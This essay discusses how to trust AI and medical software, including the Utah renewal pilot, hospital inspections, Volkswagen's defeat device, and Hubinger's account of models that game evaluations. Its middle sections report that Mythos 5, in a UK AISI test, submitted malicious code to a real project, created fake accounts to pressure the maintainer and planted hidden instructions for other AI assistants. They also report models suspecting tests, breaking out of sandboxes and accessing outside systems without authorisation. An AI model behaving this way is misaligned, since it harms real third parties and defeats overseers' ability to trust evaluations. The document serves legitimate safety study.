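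A 10% sample is good at catching repeated faults but poor at catching isolated ones. If the software makes a dangerous mistake once, there is a 90% chance that nobody will review it. If it makes the same mistake with 29 patients, the chance that the sample misses all 29 is 0.9²⁹, or about 5%. Sampling is therefore a reasonable check on the software's ordinary performance, but rare serious errors need other safeguards, such as a fixed rule that blocks a dangerous combination of drugs.

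About seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first stage, with a doctor approving every renewal. Fierce Healthcare reports the results for the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review each recommendation agreed 91% of the time. Where that doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case, and at least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases. The software referred the other 28% of requests to doctors, who thought it had been too cautious in 31% of those referrals.

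Becker's reports a higher figure from before the launch, when Doctronic told regulators that its system had matched doctors in 99.2% of 500 cases. The two comparisons may not have measured the same thing, but the difference is a good reason to have doctors check real cases before anyone relies on a company's own tests.

The reviewing doctors work with Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review. The doctors' agreement also does not show whether patients did well. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it had no strong evidence of benefits either, because it plans to measure most outcomes in later stages. Outside testers who tried to misuse the software found possible weaknesses that the ordinary cases had not revealed. The state's medical licensing board, which learned of the pilot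 only after it started, called in April for its immediate suspension.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it has been too cautious. That might help patients who now wait for a doctor unnecessarily. But the software would then be approving requests it used to refer to doctors, and there is no record from the first five months of how those patients fare without a doctor's decision. Doctors should review the first renewals under the new settings before they reach a pharmacy, even if the software already passed that stage under the old settings.

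## When a system may behave differently under test

A clean test record is evidence of a low failure rate in use only if the system behaves the same way in both settings. Learner drivers often keep to the speed limit only while an examiner sits beside them, so the examiner learns little about how fast they will drive a month later. A longer test of the same kind would not help much.

Suppose that a system recognises a share *r* of its tests and never fails one that it recognises. Whenever it does not suspect a test, it fails at a rate *q*. Its failure rate in tests is then (1 − *r*)*q*, so by the rule of three, *n* tests without a failure show only that *q* is below about

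3 ÷ [(1 − *r*)*n*]

If the system recognises nine tests in ten, testers need ten times as many clean tests to support the same claim, and if it recognises every test, no number of clean tests can support it.

The system may also suspect a test in a share *s* of real cases, which makes its failure rate in use (1 − *s*)*q*. When *s* equals *r*, the system cannot tell tests from real cases, so its failure rate is the same in both and the ordinary rule of three applies again. Similarly, a driver who thinks every car behind might be an unmarked police car keeps to the limit everywhere.

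### Hospital inspections

The Joint Commission accredits many American hospitals through unannounced inspections, but staff know the inspectors are there once they arrive. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys*, asked whether patients fare better during these visits. They studied admissions under Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, at 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012, and compared each hospital's inspection week with the three weeks before and after it.

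| Deaths within 30 days of admission | Other weeks | Inspection weeks | Adjusted difference, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hospitals | 7.21% | 7.03% | 0.12 (0.01 to 0.22) |
| Major teaching hospitals | 6.41% | 5.93% | 0.38 (0.03 to 0.74) |

The patients, their illnesses and their procedures were similar in both sets of weeks. To see whether chance could explain the result, the researchers assigned false inspection dates at random 1,000 times. The real fall in deaths was larger than 99.5% of the changes with the false dates.

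Judging a major teaching hospital only by its inspection weeks would underestimate its usual death rate by about 6%. That error is modest, but large teaching hospitals could have 3,600 fewer deaths if they were as vigilant all year as they are during inspections, according to Healthcare Dive.

The staff do not seem to have been trying to impress the inspectors, since the things inspectors look for, such as infections that patients catch in hospital, did not improve significantly. Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny* that the researchers suggest people were more careful in general while under observation. So an inspection can mislead even when nobody intends to deceive the inspectors. The researchers could detect the difference only because Medicare records deaths every week, whether or not an inspector is present.

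### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen intentionally deceived emissions testers. To sell a diesel car in the United States, a company had to show that the car's exhaust met a limit on nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs. Testers ran the car on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed pattern of speeds. From 2009, Volkswagen sold cars with engine software that detected this test from signs such as wheels turning while the steering wheel stayed still. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency.

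The laboratory readings accurately showed that the cars could meet the limit, but they were no evidence that the cars would meet it on the road. More runs on the rollers would only have confirmed the laboratory result.

Engineers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment and driving them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had passed in the laboratory. When Californian regulators pressed the company to explain, it recalled the cars and updated their software, but emissions remained too high. In September 2015, with the regulators threatening not to approve its next models, Volkswagen admitted what it had done. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

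The hospital and Volkswagen tests both produced misleading behavioural evidence, and in both cases further behavioural evidence revealed this. Road measurements were enough to show that the cars polluted too much, so nobody had to examine the engine software to find that out. But the measurements alone could not show that anyone had cheated, since a faulty part might have given the same readings. Investigators needed the company's admission and, later, the code itself to establish that the cheating had occurred.

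The company stood to gain from passing the test, so it programmed the engine software, which had no aims of its own, to detect when it was being tested.

### What a model can do and what it will do

*When can we trust model evaluations?* (Hubinger, 2023), an early account of this problem for AI, separates capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do something if it tried, from alignment evaluations, which test when it would try. In these terms, regulators used Volkswagen's laboratory result as evidence of what the cars would do, when it showed only what they could do.

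Good intentions are much easier to fake than knowledge. A doctor who passes a licensing examination without cheating must know the answers, though one who wanted to fail could easily pretend not to know them. Harold Shipman had real medical knowledge, but he murdered patients who believed he cared about them.

Hubinger thinks developers can often expose a hidden ability by training the model on the task before they test it, because training should remove the habit of failing on purpose. There are two ways this could go wrong:

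- If the training rewards successful attempts, a model could avoid ever making one, so there would be nothing to reward. Hubinger calls this exploration hacking.
- If the training uses worked examples, the model would have to interfere with how the training changes its own weights. Hubinger calls this gradient hacking and expects it to remain very difficult until models are well beyond human ability.

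But testers can't find out whether a model would do something by default by training it to do that thing. They usually have to put the model in a situation and watch what it does, and a model that detects the test can control the result. Hubinger concludes that such tests should be trusted only if there is a reason, independent of all tests of this kind, to believe that the model is not gaming them. In practice, Hubinger thinks, this probably requires that the model have no awareness of its own situation.

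More realistic tests would help, but Hubinger doubts they can solve the problem, and uses an example from the AI researcher Paul Christiano to explain why. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two primes that nobody has publicly found. Anyone shown the primes could check them with a single multiplication. A model could therefore behave well until it sees the primes, and no tester could produce them to find out what it does next.

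The example shows that a good record cannot rule out a plan to misbehave on some rare signal. It does not show that ordinary tests give the wrong failure rate for ordinary work, because a model like that would also behave well in nearly all real use. A good record cannot rule out such a plan in a person either. A bank cannot prove that a cashier would never steal, but it limits what one cashier can take.

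In 2023 Hubinger saw no urgent need for good alignment evaluations, because most models could not have caused a catastrophe even if they had tried. That argument is less reassuring now. According to Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI judged in November 2026 that its model GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity capabilities.

### Situations too dangerous to test

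Some tests would be unsafe to run even on a model that never pretends, such as giving it control of a power grid to see whether it would abuse that control. As the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has described, developers can study a model's behaviour only where misbehaviour would do limited harm, and must then predict how it will behave where misbehaviour could be disastrous. Carlsmith treats faking as a separate obstacle. Even after ruling it out, developers still have to know that good behaviour will carry over to the dangerous situations, and they may not get a second chance if they are wrong.

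Airlines face a milder version of this problem. Pilots practise for engine failures in simulators because causing real ones would be too dangerous. This works because airlines can compare the simulations with decades of records of real emergencies, and because pilots are at least as motivated to land safely in a real emergency as in a simulator. No such records exist for AI systems with the power to cause a catastrophe, and a model might be able to achieve more by misbehaving when it has that power than it could in a test.

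Making tests realistic solves only part of this problem. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, developed tests that models could not reliably distinguish from real use. But AISI cautions that its current methods might not catch a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when confident of success.

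Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), considers how people might defer to AI on nearly everything that matters for managing the risks of AI. The AI systems would design their own successors and make strategic decisions, often on questions where people could not check the answers. Before discussing how to make this safer, Greenblatt assumes that someone has separately dealt with several problems that could make behavioural tests very misleading:

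- scheming, in which an AI system works against people while appearing to cooperate
- data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training data to plant unwanted behaviour
- people who hijack the system or talk it out of its safeguards
- a system that behaves differently in tests because it is aware of them

Greenblatt sets scheming aside while acknowledging that avoiding it is a large part of the difficulty. This is a reasonable way to study the rest, but the behavioural tests in Greenblatt's plan can't justify deference until the problem of scheming is solved. Hubinger similarly requires that the reason for believing a model isn't gaming its tests come from something other than those tests.

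Greenblatt would also defer only to systems slightly more capable than the work requires, because weaker systems are less likely to scheme. People can defer on only some tasks and, for the rest, keep safeguards that would work even if the system were untrustworthy. A clinic does something similar on a small scale when it lets software clear the plainly normal mammograms and has radiologists read the others.

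### The AI Security Institute's July incident

In July 2026, UK AISI tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated computer network. At the time, AISI ran such tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with internet access and some safety filters off, according to its *Incident Report*. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

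In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept the code. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. The attack caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. AISI could not initially say when the model had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). To investigate, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident with the facts spelled out (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

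On long tasks, a model periodically summarizes its earlier work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and removed wording that described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, or that the internet was real. Another program invented the results of whatever the model did next, so nothing reached the internet.

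With all 16 clarifications in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. But when the researchers stopped and asked it directly, it usually needed only about four clarifications to answer that the attack would be harmful and outside its task. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced the attacks to 3 of 25 runs.

If the model had attacked only because it mistook the maintainer for a character in the exercise, the added facts should have stopped it. They did not, though an explicit order usually did. So a mistake about the target is unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, the replays were simulations, and the model may have correctly suspected this.

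Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it favoured conclusions that let it finish the job. They listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, all of which supported the answer that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 argued that the project's files showed signs of AI coding tools, which plenty of human programmers use. The researchers suspect that training favoured this kind of reasoning, but call their evidence relatively indirect because they lack information about how Anthropic trained the model. Much of their analysis also depends on what models write about themselves, which is hard to verify.

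None of this suggests that Mythos 5 was trying to look safe to its testers, since it would then have left the maintainer alone. Recognising a test can make a system's record look either better or worse than its behaviour in real use. Volkswagen's software behaved well when it detected a test, while Mythos 5 treated the idea that its surroundings were fake as permission to behave badly.

### Clean results that are hard to interpret

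The same researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how often each would attack an outsider. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs. Anthropic's later models tried far less often, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none.

This may be real progress, but evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell or tendency to suspect that someone is testing it, rose at the same time. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of its runs, and later Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

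Practical obstacles can also keep a model from misbehaving in a test. When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, its reasoning mostly cited such obstacles, such as being unable to open an email account. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code, but it too mostly cited obstacles, so the result is weak evidence about what it would do without them.

Two tests ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in opposite orders, though the tests measured somewhat different things. OpenAI tested whether a model with a very hard task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. In AISI's exercises, GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%.

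GPT-6 Astra's suspicion that it was being tested may have affected both results. In 89% of AISI's runs, it wrote that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate what it would do to real people. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that in a related OpenAI test the model reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half the cases. If it did the same in the test with no failures, that result may overstate how well it behaves. OpenAI later added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

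The latest system cards, which are developers' reports on a new model's abilities and risks, describe more signs that models suspect they are being tested. OpenAI found more signs of this evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, as Zvi notes. Suspicions of being tested appeared more often in the output of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 than in that of any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. In its tests of whether models would break out of a restricted computer environment, the rate fell from 39% for Mythos 5 to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, and some of that fall could be due to the model suspecting a test.

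### What suspicion reveals about motives

Anthropic tried to separate the two explanations in 2025. Its Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved unusually well after recognising a test, so researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then misbehaved more in some cases, but still did at least as well as earlier Claude models, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. Suspicion therefore seems to explain only part of the improvement.

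Anthropic saw no sign that Sonnet 4.5 was trying to deceive anyone. It suggested that recognising a test might simply make the model's ethical principles more salient, much as seeing an inspector seems to make hospital staff more careful. In both cases the record makes ordinary behaviour look better than it is, even though the motive is innocent.

OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about how people will grade or oversee it. OpenAI says metagaming is harmless in itself but necessary for getting around some safeguards, and that it can be hard to tell whether a model does it for its own sake or as a means to something else. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on its behaviour.

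These findings show that leading models are increasingly able to treat tests differently, but not that any of them has a hidden aim. Testers still have to allow for the possibility that a model behaves differently under test, as Anthropic did with another model, Claude Haiku 4.5. According to a passage quoted in Willison (2025), Anthropic declined to publish full results from one set of tests because the model had so often recognised them as tests.

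Testers should be slower to dismiss bad behaviour on the grounds that the model thought it was in a simulation, because a model can think the same during real work and misbehave then too. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that models claimed to be in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which testers mistakenly told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

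### Why a scan reader is different

Most AI systems in use are much simpler than Mythos 5. A scan reader receives an image and returns a score. It has no information about who is looking or what will happen as a result, and it doesn't remember earlier scans or plan for later ones. Its training rewarded it for matching known diagnoses, and behaving well only under observation would have earned no extra reward. Hubinger's worry depends on a model that understands its situation, and there is no reason to think a scan reader does.

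Carlsmith's problem hardly arises either, because a clinic can safely test scan-reading software on the very cases it will meet. Researchers in London did this when they ran Google's software alongside the usual readers. If the software had missed a cancer in that trial, it would have been the same mistake as in real use, but it would not have harmed the patient.

This is a good reply for most software that sorts images, predicts demand or flags suspicious payments. Such systems can still do worse in use than in tests when the cases change, but that is distribution shift, which a clinic can look for by comparing results.

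However, the engine software in Volkswagen's cars had no understanding or motive either. A company that knows which images a regulator will use could train its scan reader on them, or adjust the product until it scores well on them without improving much on other images. Engineers can also fit a product to a test by accident if they keep tuning it against the same one. A regulator can prevent both by using images the company has never seen.

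The people who work with the software may also change their behaviour. Radiologists who know that researchers are counting their mistakes may read more carefully than they will once the study ends. In a randomised trial like MASAI, this should affect both groups, so the comparison may still be fair even if both do better than they would in ordinary work.

### When the worry can be set aside

A hospital need not worry that a system will behave differently under test if neither the system nor the people around it can tell which cases will be scored. The simplest way to do this is to pick a random sample of ordinary cases and score them afterwards, without marking them in advance. American mammography clinics come close to this by comparing all their readings with later pathology results. The method works only where mistakes are eventually discovered.

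There is also little reason to worry if nobody who shapes the system's behaviour would gain from a difference between tests and use. Software that reads scans has no interests, so the hospital has to ask whether the manufacturer or the hospital's own staff would gain. A manufacturer paid according to the cancers found in ordinary use, for example, would have less reason to care about looking good in a trial.

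A general-purpose agent like Mythos 5 may recognise a test, and nobody yet knows enough about what drives its behaviour to say that recognition makes no difference. Its record can still justify giving it tasks in which a failure would do limited harm and someone would soon notice. Where a single failure could be catastrophic and no safe test can reproduce the situation, more passed tests are not enough, and people need another kind of evidence before they rely on the agent.

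## What a user gains by checking the answer or reading an explanation

Under the strong audit demand, every patient would have to examine an AI scan reader before relying on it. A patient cannot interpret the network's weights or run a trial, but she can read any explanation that comes with the result and compare the result with her own opinion. She could also check some kinds of answer without relying on the system that produced them, though this is possible for few medical answers.

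### An experiment with skin lesions

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations help people judge an AI system's answers. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026 under a different title, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

In one experiment, 623 people without medical training each looked at 12 photographs of moles and judged whether each mole was harmless or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The researchers chose each person's photographs so that the AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the answer, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or plain-language reasons written by the language model GPT-4V.

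| Help from the AI | Change in accuracy overall (percentage points) | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written reasons | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Every kind of help raised accuracy overall, from an average of 69.7% to 75.8%. But the more an explanation helped when the AI was right, the more harm it did when the AI was wrong. The explanations seem to have made people follow the AI more often without helping them spot its mistakes.

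This is partly because a separate image classifier diagnosed the moles, and GPT-4V then wrote reasons to support each diagnosis, whether or not it was correct. When the classifier mistook a harmless but irregular mole for a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that the mole's two halves had different shapes. Doctors do look for this sign, and a layperson had no way of knowing that it meant little here. Participants even found vague or generic explanations more convincing, according to Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*.

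An explanation like this can still improve a product's results. Suppose the effects in the table stayed the same however often the AI was right, and call that share *a*. Written reasons would then do better than the answer alone if

13.4*a* − 21.1(1 − *a*) > 8.6*a* − 14.6(1 − *a*)

which is true when *a* is above about 58%. A company whose system was right more often than that could add written reasons and truthfully report that its users had become more accurate, even if the reasons never helped anyone catch a mistake. To find out whether explanations help people check an AI system, researchers have to look separately at the cases it gets wrong.

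The participants would have done even better by accepting every answer from the AI, which would have given them 83.3% accuracy, compared with about 77% for those who read the written reasons. However, overall accuracy counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm equally, and most of the improvement came from recognising harmless moles.

### Whether medical training protects people

In the other experiment, 153 primary care doctors had to name a skin disease from a photograph, without a list of options. They were right 11.5% of the time without AI and about 33% with it. Seeing only the AI's answer helped them most and written reasons helped least, although the difference could easily be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed.

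Orson Xu, who led the study, told Columbia that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while for other people the explanation becomes part of the evidence. This is plausible, but the doctors' accuracy is weak support for it, because doctors who are right only 11.5% of the time can't become much less accurate. Better evidence is that 320 medical students deferred to the AI more than the doctors did on the same task.

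However, *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which wrong advice from a language model reduced doctors' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, even though the doctors had 20 hours of training in using AI. So medical training doesn't reliably protect against bad advice.

Written reasons did have one benefit for the doctors in Xu's study. Their confidence matched their accuracy more closely, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08 without AI, which could help them decide when to ask a colleague.

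The order also mattered. Some participants made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, while others saw the AI's first. Average final accuracy was about the same, but those who saw the AI's diagnosis first did worse when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

### Whether an expert's view should replace one's own

Someone who has formed her own opinion still has to decide what to do if the AI disagrees. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that once you recognise someone as an authority on a question, their judgement should replace your own reasons instead of being added to them, a view called preemptionism. Lange (2025) discusses this view in *Epistemic Deference to AI* and asks whether it should apply to AI.

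The main argument for preemptionism is that if a radiologist is right about scans more often than you are, you will be right most often by always adopting the radiologist's answer. Each time you let your own impression change that answer, you are more likely to replace a correct answer with a wrong one than to correct a mistake. Hardwig reached a similar conclusion about the patient who spends an evening reading about breast imaging.

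Lange thinks the argument is especially tempting for AI, which may be more accurate than any human expert and does not get tired. But he also thinks that the usual objections to preemptionism are stronger for AI:

- An authority may not know everything that the layperson knows. Users who have seen an AI system succeed many times may wrongly assume that it has already considered their reasons.
- People who give up their own reasons have little left with which to judge the authority. It can be hard to escape a bad human authority, and Lange thinks AI is worse because it does not hesitate or show self-doubt.
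- People who defer to a human expert can often learn some of the expert's reasons. An AI system may take away a doctor's reasons for a diagnosis and offer only a verdict in return.

The claim about hesitation is too broad. Many scan readers give a score instead of a plain yes or no, so a clinic can see which cases were close. The first objection is more convincing, because a scan reader has no information about the patient except the image.

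Lange prefers a total evidence view, on which an authority's judgement is a strong reason that people should weigh together with their other reasons. His version tells users to defer to an AI system with a proven advantage unless one of four things is true:

1. The question is outside the area in which people have validated the system.
2. There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
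3. A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
4. The user has a reason of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

A patient can rarely establish either of the first two herself. She doesn't know which scanners the software's makers tested it on, or whether other clinics have noticed too many recalls, so she needs the clinic or a regulator to tell her. But the fourth may depend on something that only she knows. If she can feel a lump in her breast, she should see a doctor even if the software reports a normal mammogram.

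If none of these grounds applies, Lange's user defers, as a preemptionist would. A preemptionist could also accept the first two grounds, since a system that is unreliable on a question is not an authority on it. Lange and the preemptionist disagree about what to do when the system is an authority but the user, or another expert, has a reason to think it is wrong this time.

Lange adds that doctors who keep weighing their own reasons will be less likely to lose their skills. He believes few current AI systems deserve this much deference, although some medical imaging systems come close after rigorous clinical testing.

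### When a doctor should override the AI

Suppose that a doctor and an AI system separately answer 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a mole is cancerous. The AI is right 90% of the time and the doctor 80%, and their errors are independent. The expected results are:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 72 | 8 |
| Doctor wrong | 18 | 2 |

The doctor and the AI disagree in 26 cases, and the AI is right in 18 of them, or 69%. If the doctor always follows the AI, 90 of the final answers will be right. If she overrides it in a random half of their disagreements, 85 will be right, and if she overrides it in all of them, 80 will be right.

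So a doctor who knows only these accuracy figures should follow the AI every time, even on the total evidence view. But she can still use her own opinion to judge how likely the AI is to be right. When the two agree, they are right in 72 of 74 cases, or 97%. When they disagree, the AI has only a 69% chance of being right. A strict preemptionist would put the AI's chance at 90% in both situations, and so would not treat the disagreement as a warning.

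A hospital could act on that warning by sending the 26 disagreements to a second doctor and going with the majority. If the second doctor is also right 80% of the time, independently of the other two, about 93 of the 100 final answers will be right. Amoei and colleagues recommend that hospitals handle disagreements this way.

The doctor can also improve on the AI alone if she is good at choosing when to override it. Let *u* be the share of the AI's 8 correctable mistakes that she overrides, and *v* the share of the 18 cases in which she would be overriding a correct answer. The number of right answers is then

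90 + 8*u* − 18*v*

Her overrides help only if *u* is more than 2.25 times *v*. For example, if she corrects six of the eight mistakes and spoils three of the 18 correct answers, 93 answers will be right. More generally, an override helps if the AI is more likely to be wrong than right, given everything the doctor knows about the case.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, call useful overrides "corrective overriding" and harmful ones "detrimental overriding". They also discuss the psychologist Paul Meehl's "broken leg" cases. In his example, a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but you know he has just broken his leg. You should override the formula, however good its record, because it did not use that fact. A doctor is in a similar position if the software flags a distorted area on a mammogram and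 she knows the woman recently had surgery there. This is Lange's fourth ground. A vague feeling that the software is wrong is a much weaker reason to override it, because the doctor probably has that feeling in many cases where she is wrong herself.

Overriding the AI successfully becomes harder as the AI improves. If the AI were right 99% of the time and the doctor still 80%, *u* would have to be about 25 times *v*. Campagner and colleagues analysed seven clinical case studies and found a "dominance trap", in which a large advantage for the AI discourages doctors from correcting it even when they could.

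### When doctors and AI make the same mistakes

The example assumed independent errors, but some cases are difficult for everyone. Amoei and colleagues cite a study of mammograms in which the lesions that radiologists found difficult were also difficult for AI. They also cite a 1986 experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a computer program failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance.

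Suppose that the doctor and the AI are both wrong in six cases out of 100 instead of two, though each is as accurate as before. The AI now makes only four mistakes that the doctor could correct, so even if the doctor overrode it in exactly those four cases, only 94 decisions would be right. When the two agree, they are now right 93% of the time instead of 97%.

When a doctor and an AI discuss a case, their errors can also become less independent. In 58 cases sampled from a randomised trial, a language model gave every diagnosis on the doctor's list 48% of the time when it answered after the doctor, but 3% of the time when it answered first. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore have the doctor and the AI each answer before seeing the other's answer.

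### How well people and AI do together

Pooled studies suggest that people who work with AI often fail to beat it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers on generative AI in many fields. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, which would put the average person with AI ahead of about 70% of people without it. But in experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better on its own, by 0.35 standard deviations. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work. However, a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern.

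Clinical studies have had similar results. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) reanalysed 8,723 readings of chest X-rays and possible melanomas in six settings. In all six, clinicians with AI scored higher than clinicians alone but lower than the AI alone. Some of the gains over clinicians alone were small enough to be chance. With melanomas, clinicians who saw the AI's explanations scored slightly further below the AI than those who saw only its answers.

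*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten suitable studies that compared clinicians with and without a language model. In the two that scored diagnosis and management together, clinicians scored about 4.9 percentage points higher with the model's help, but the estimated effect at another hospital ranged from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. The review also found that clinicians with AI did not always beat AI alone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a broader review of 140 studies, sounds more positive because most of those studies reported benefits, but doctors who do better with AI than without it may still do worse than the AI alone.

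Clinicians can do worse by trusting AI too little as well as too much. A keynote summarised in *Third annual transplant AI symposium* described a randomised study of 227 radiologists. The AI outperformed 78% of them on one measure, yet its help did not improve their average accuracy because they gave its answers too little weight. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), doctors who could consult a chatbot about their cases scored below the best models working alone. They left many of the chatbot's good recommendations out of their answers. Including all its recommendations would have raised their scores above the chatbot's own.

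Urging doctors to trust AI more would have helped in these two studies but made things worse in the trial with wrong advice. In the example, more trust lowers both *u* and *v*. Doctors need to get better at telling the AI's mistakes from their own, and to do that they have to find out afterwards who was right. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the 74 studies in an earlier review and argues that people did poorly with AI partly because the experimenters gave too little attention to human learning.

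Other ways of combining people and AI work better. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* describes a study that collected separate diagnoses from doctors and language models for more than 2,000 written cases. Combining the diagnoses by a fixed method gave better results than using either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but they caution that the division of work may not have caused the improvement. People also add more when they are the stronger partner. In the 2024 review, combinations beat the better partner by 0.46 when the person was better and fell short by 0.54 when the AI was better, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026).

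This evidence doesn't show that hospitals should remove the doctor. A few thousand readings are too few to tell us much about rare serious errors, and in many experiments the doctor sees only the image that the AI sees, so the doctor has little chance to notice an unusual fact that the AI lacks. But hospitals should not assume that letting a doctor overrule the software makes its answers more accurate. They have to compare the doctor using the software against the software alone.

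### Answers that anyone can check

The reliability of a source doesn't matter when a user can check the answer directly. In the logic puzzle 3-SAT, you set a large number of switches to on or off to meet a long list of conditions, each involving three switches. Finding a solution can take an enormous search, but anyone who is given one can go down the list and confirm that it meets every condition, whether it came from an expert, a dishonest machine or a lucky guess.

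Computers can now check many mathematical proofs. In the language Lean, the author writes a statement and its proof in full detail, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows by fixed rules. A mathematician who would need weeks to read a proof can have Lean check it instead.

AI systems can write proofs of this kind too. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, and gave its proofs in Lean. People had first translated the problems into Lean.

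Nobody needed to audit AlphaProof or know its track record before accepting its proofs. But Lean checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement, so people still have to make sure that the statement means what they think it means. A small change in wording can make a hard statement trivial. Compare these two:

- There is one program that solves 3-SAT puzzles of every size quickly.
- For every size, there is a program that solves 3-SAT puzzles of that size quickly.

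The second statement is trivially true, because each size has finitely many puzzles and a program could store all the answers. Lean would accept a proof of it, and a careless reader might mistake that for a proof of the first. So someone who understands the subject has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, though this is usually far less work than reading the proof.

People also have to trust the proof's axioms, the kernel, and the computer that runs it. These are easier to trust than a neural network because many other proofs depend on them, and people can run the same proof through independently written checkers. A layperson still relies on experts for all of this, but the experts can check it without knowing anything about the AI.

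Few medical decisions can be checked by proof. A mammogram, for example, can show that a woman probably doesn't have cancer, but it can't prove that she is healthy. Software engineers might prove that a drug pump never exceeds a set dose, but finding the right dose takes clinical trials. Patients and doctors can also check some parts of an AI system's advice, such as its arithmetic or whether a guideline it cites contains the recommendation.

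A doctor can check a suspicious mammogram with a biopsy, but one tissue sample can't confirm that a breast is healthy, just as trying one combination of values can't confirm that a 3-SAT puzzle has no solution. Patients still need long follow-up studies, like the one by Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, to judge how far to rely on a normal result.

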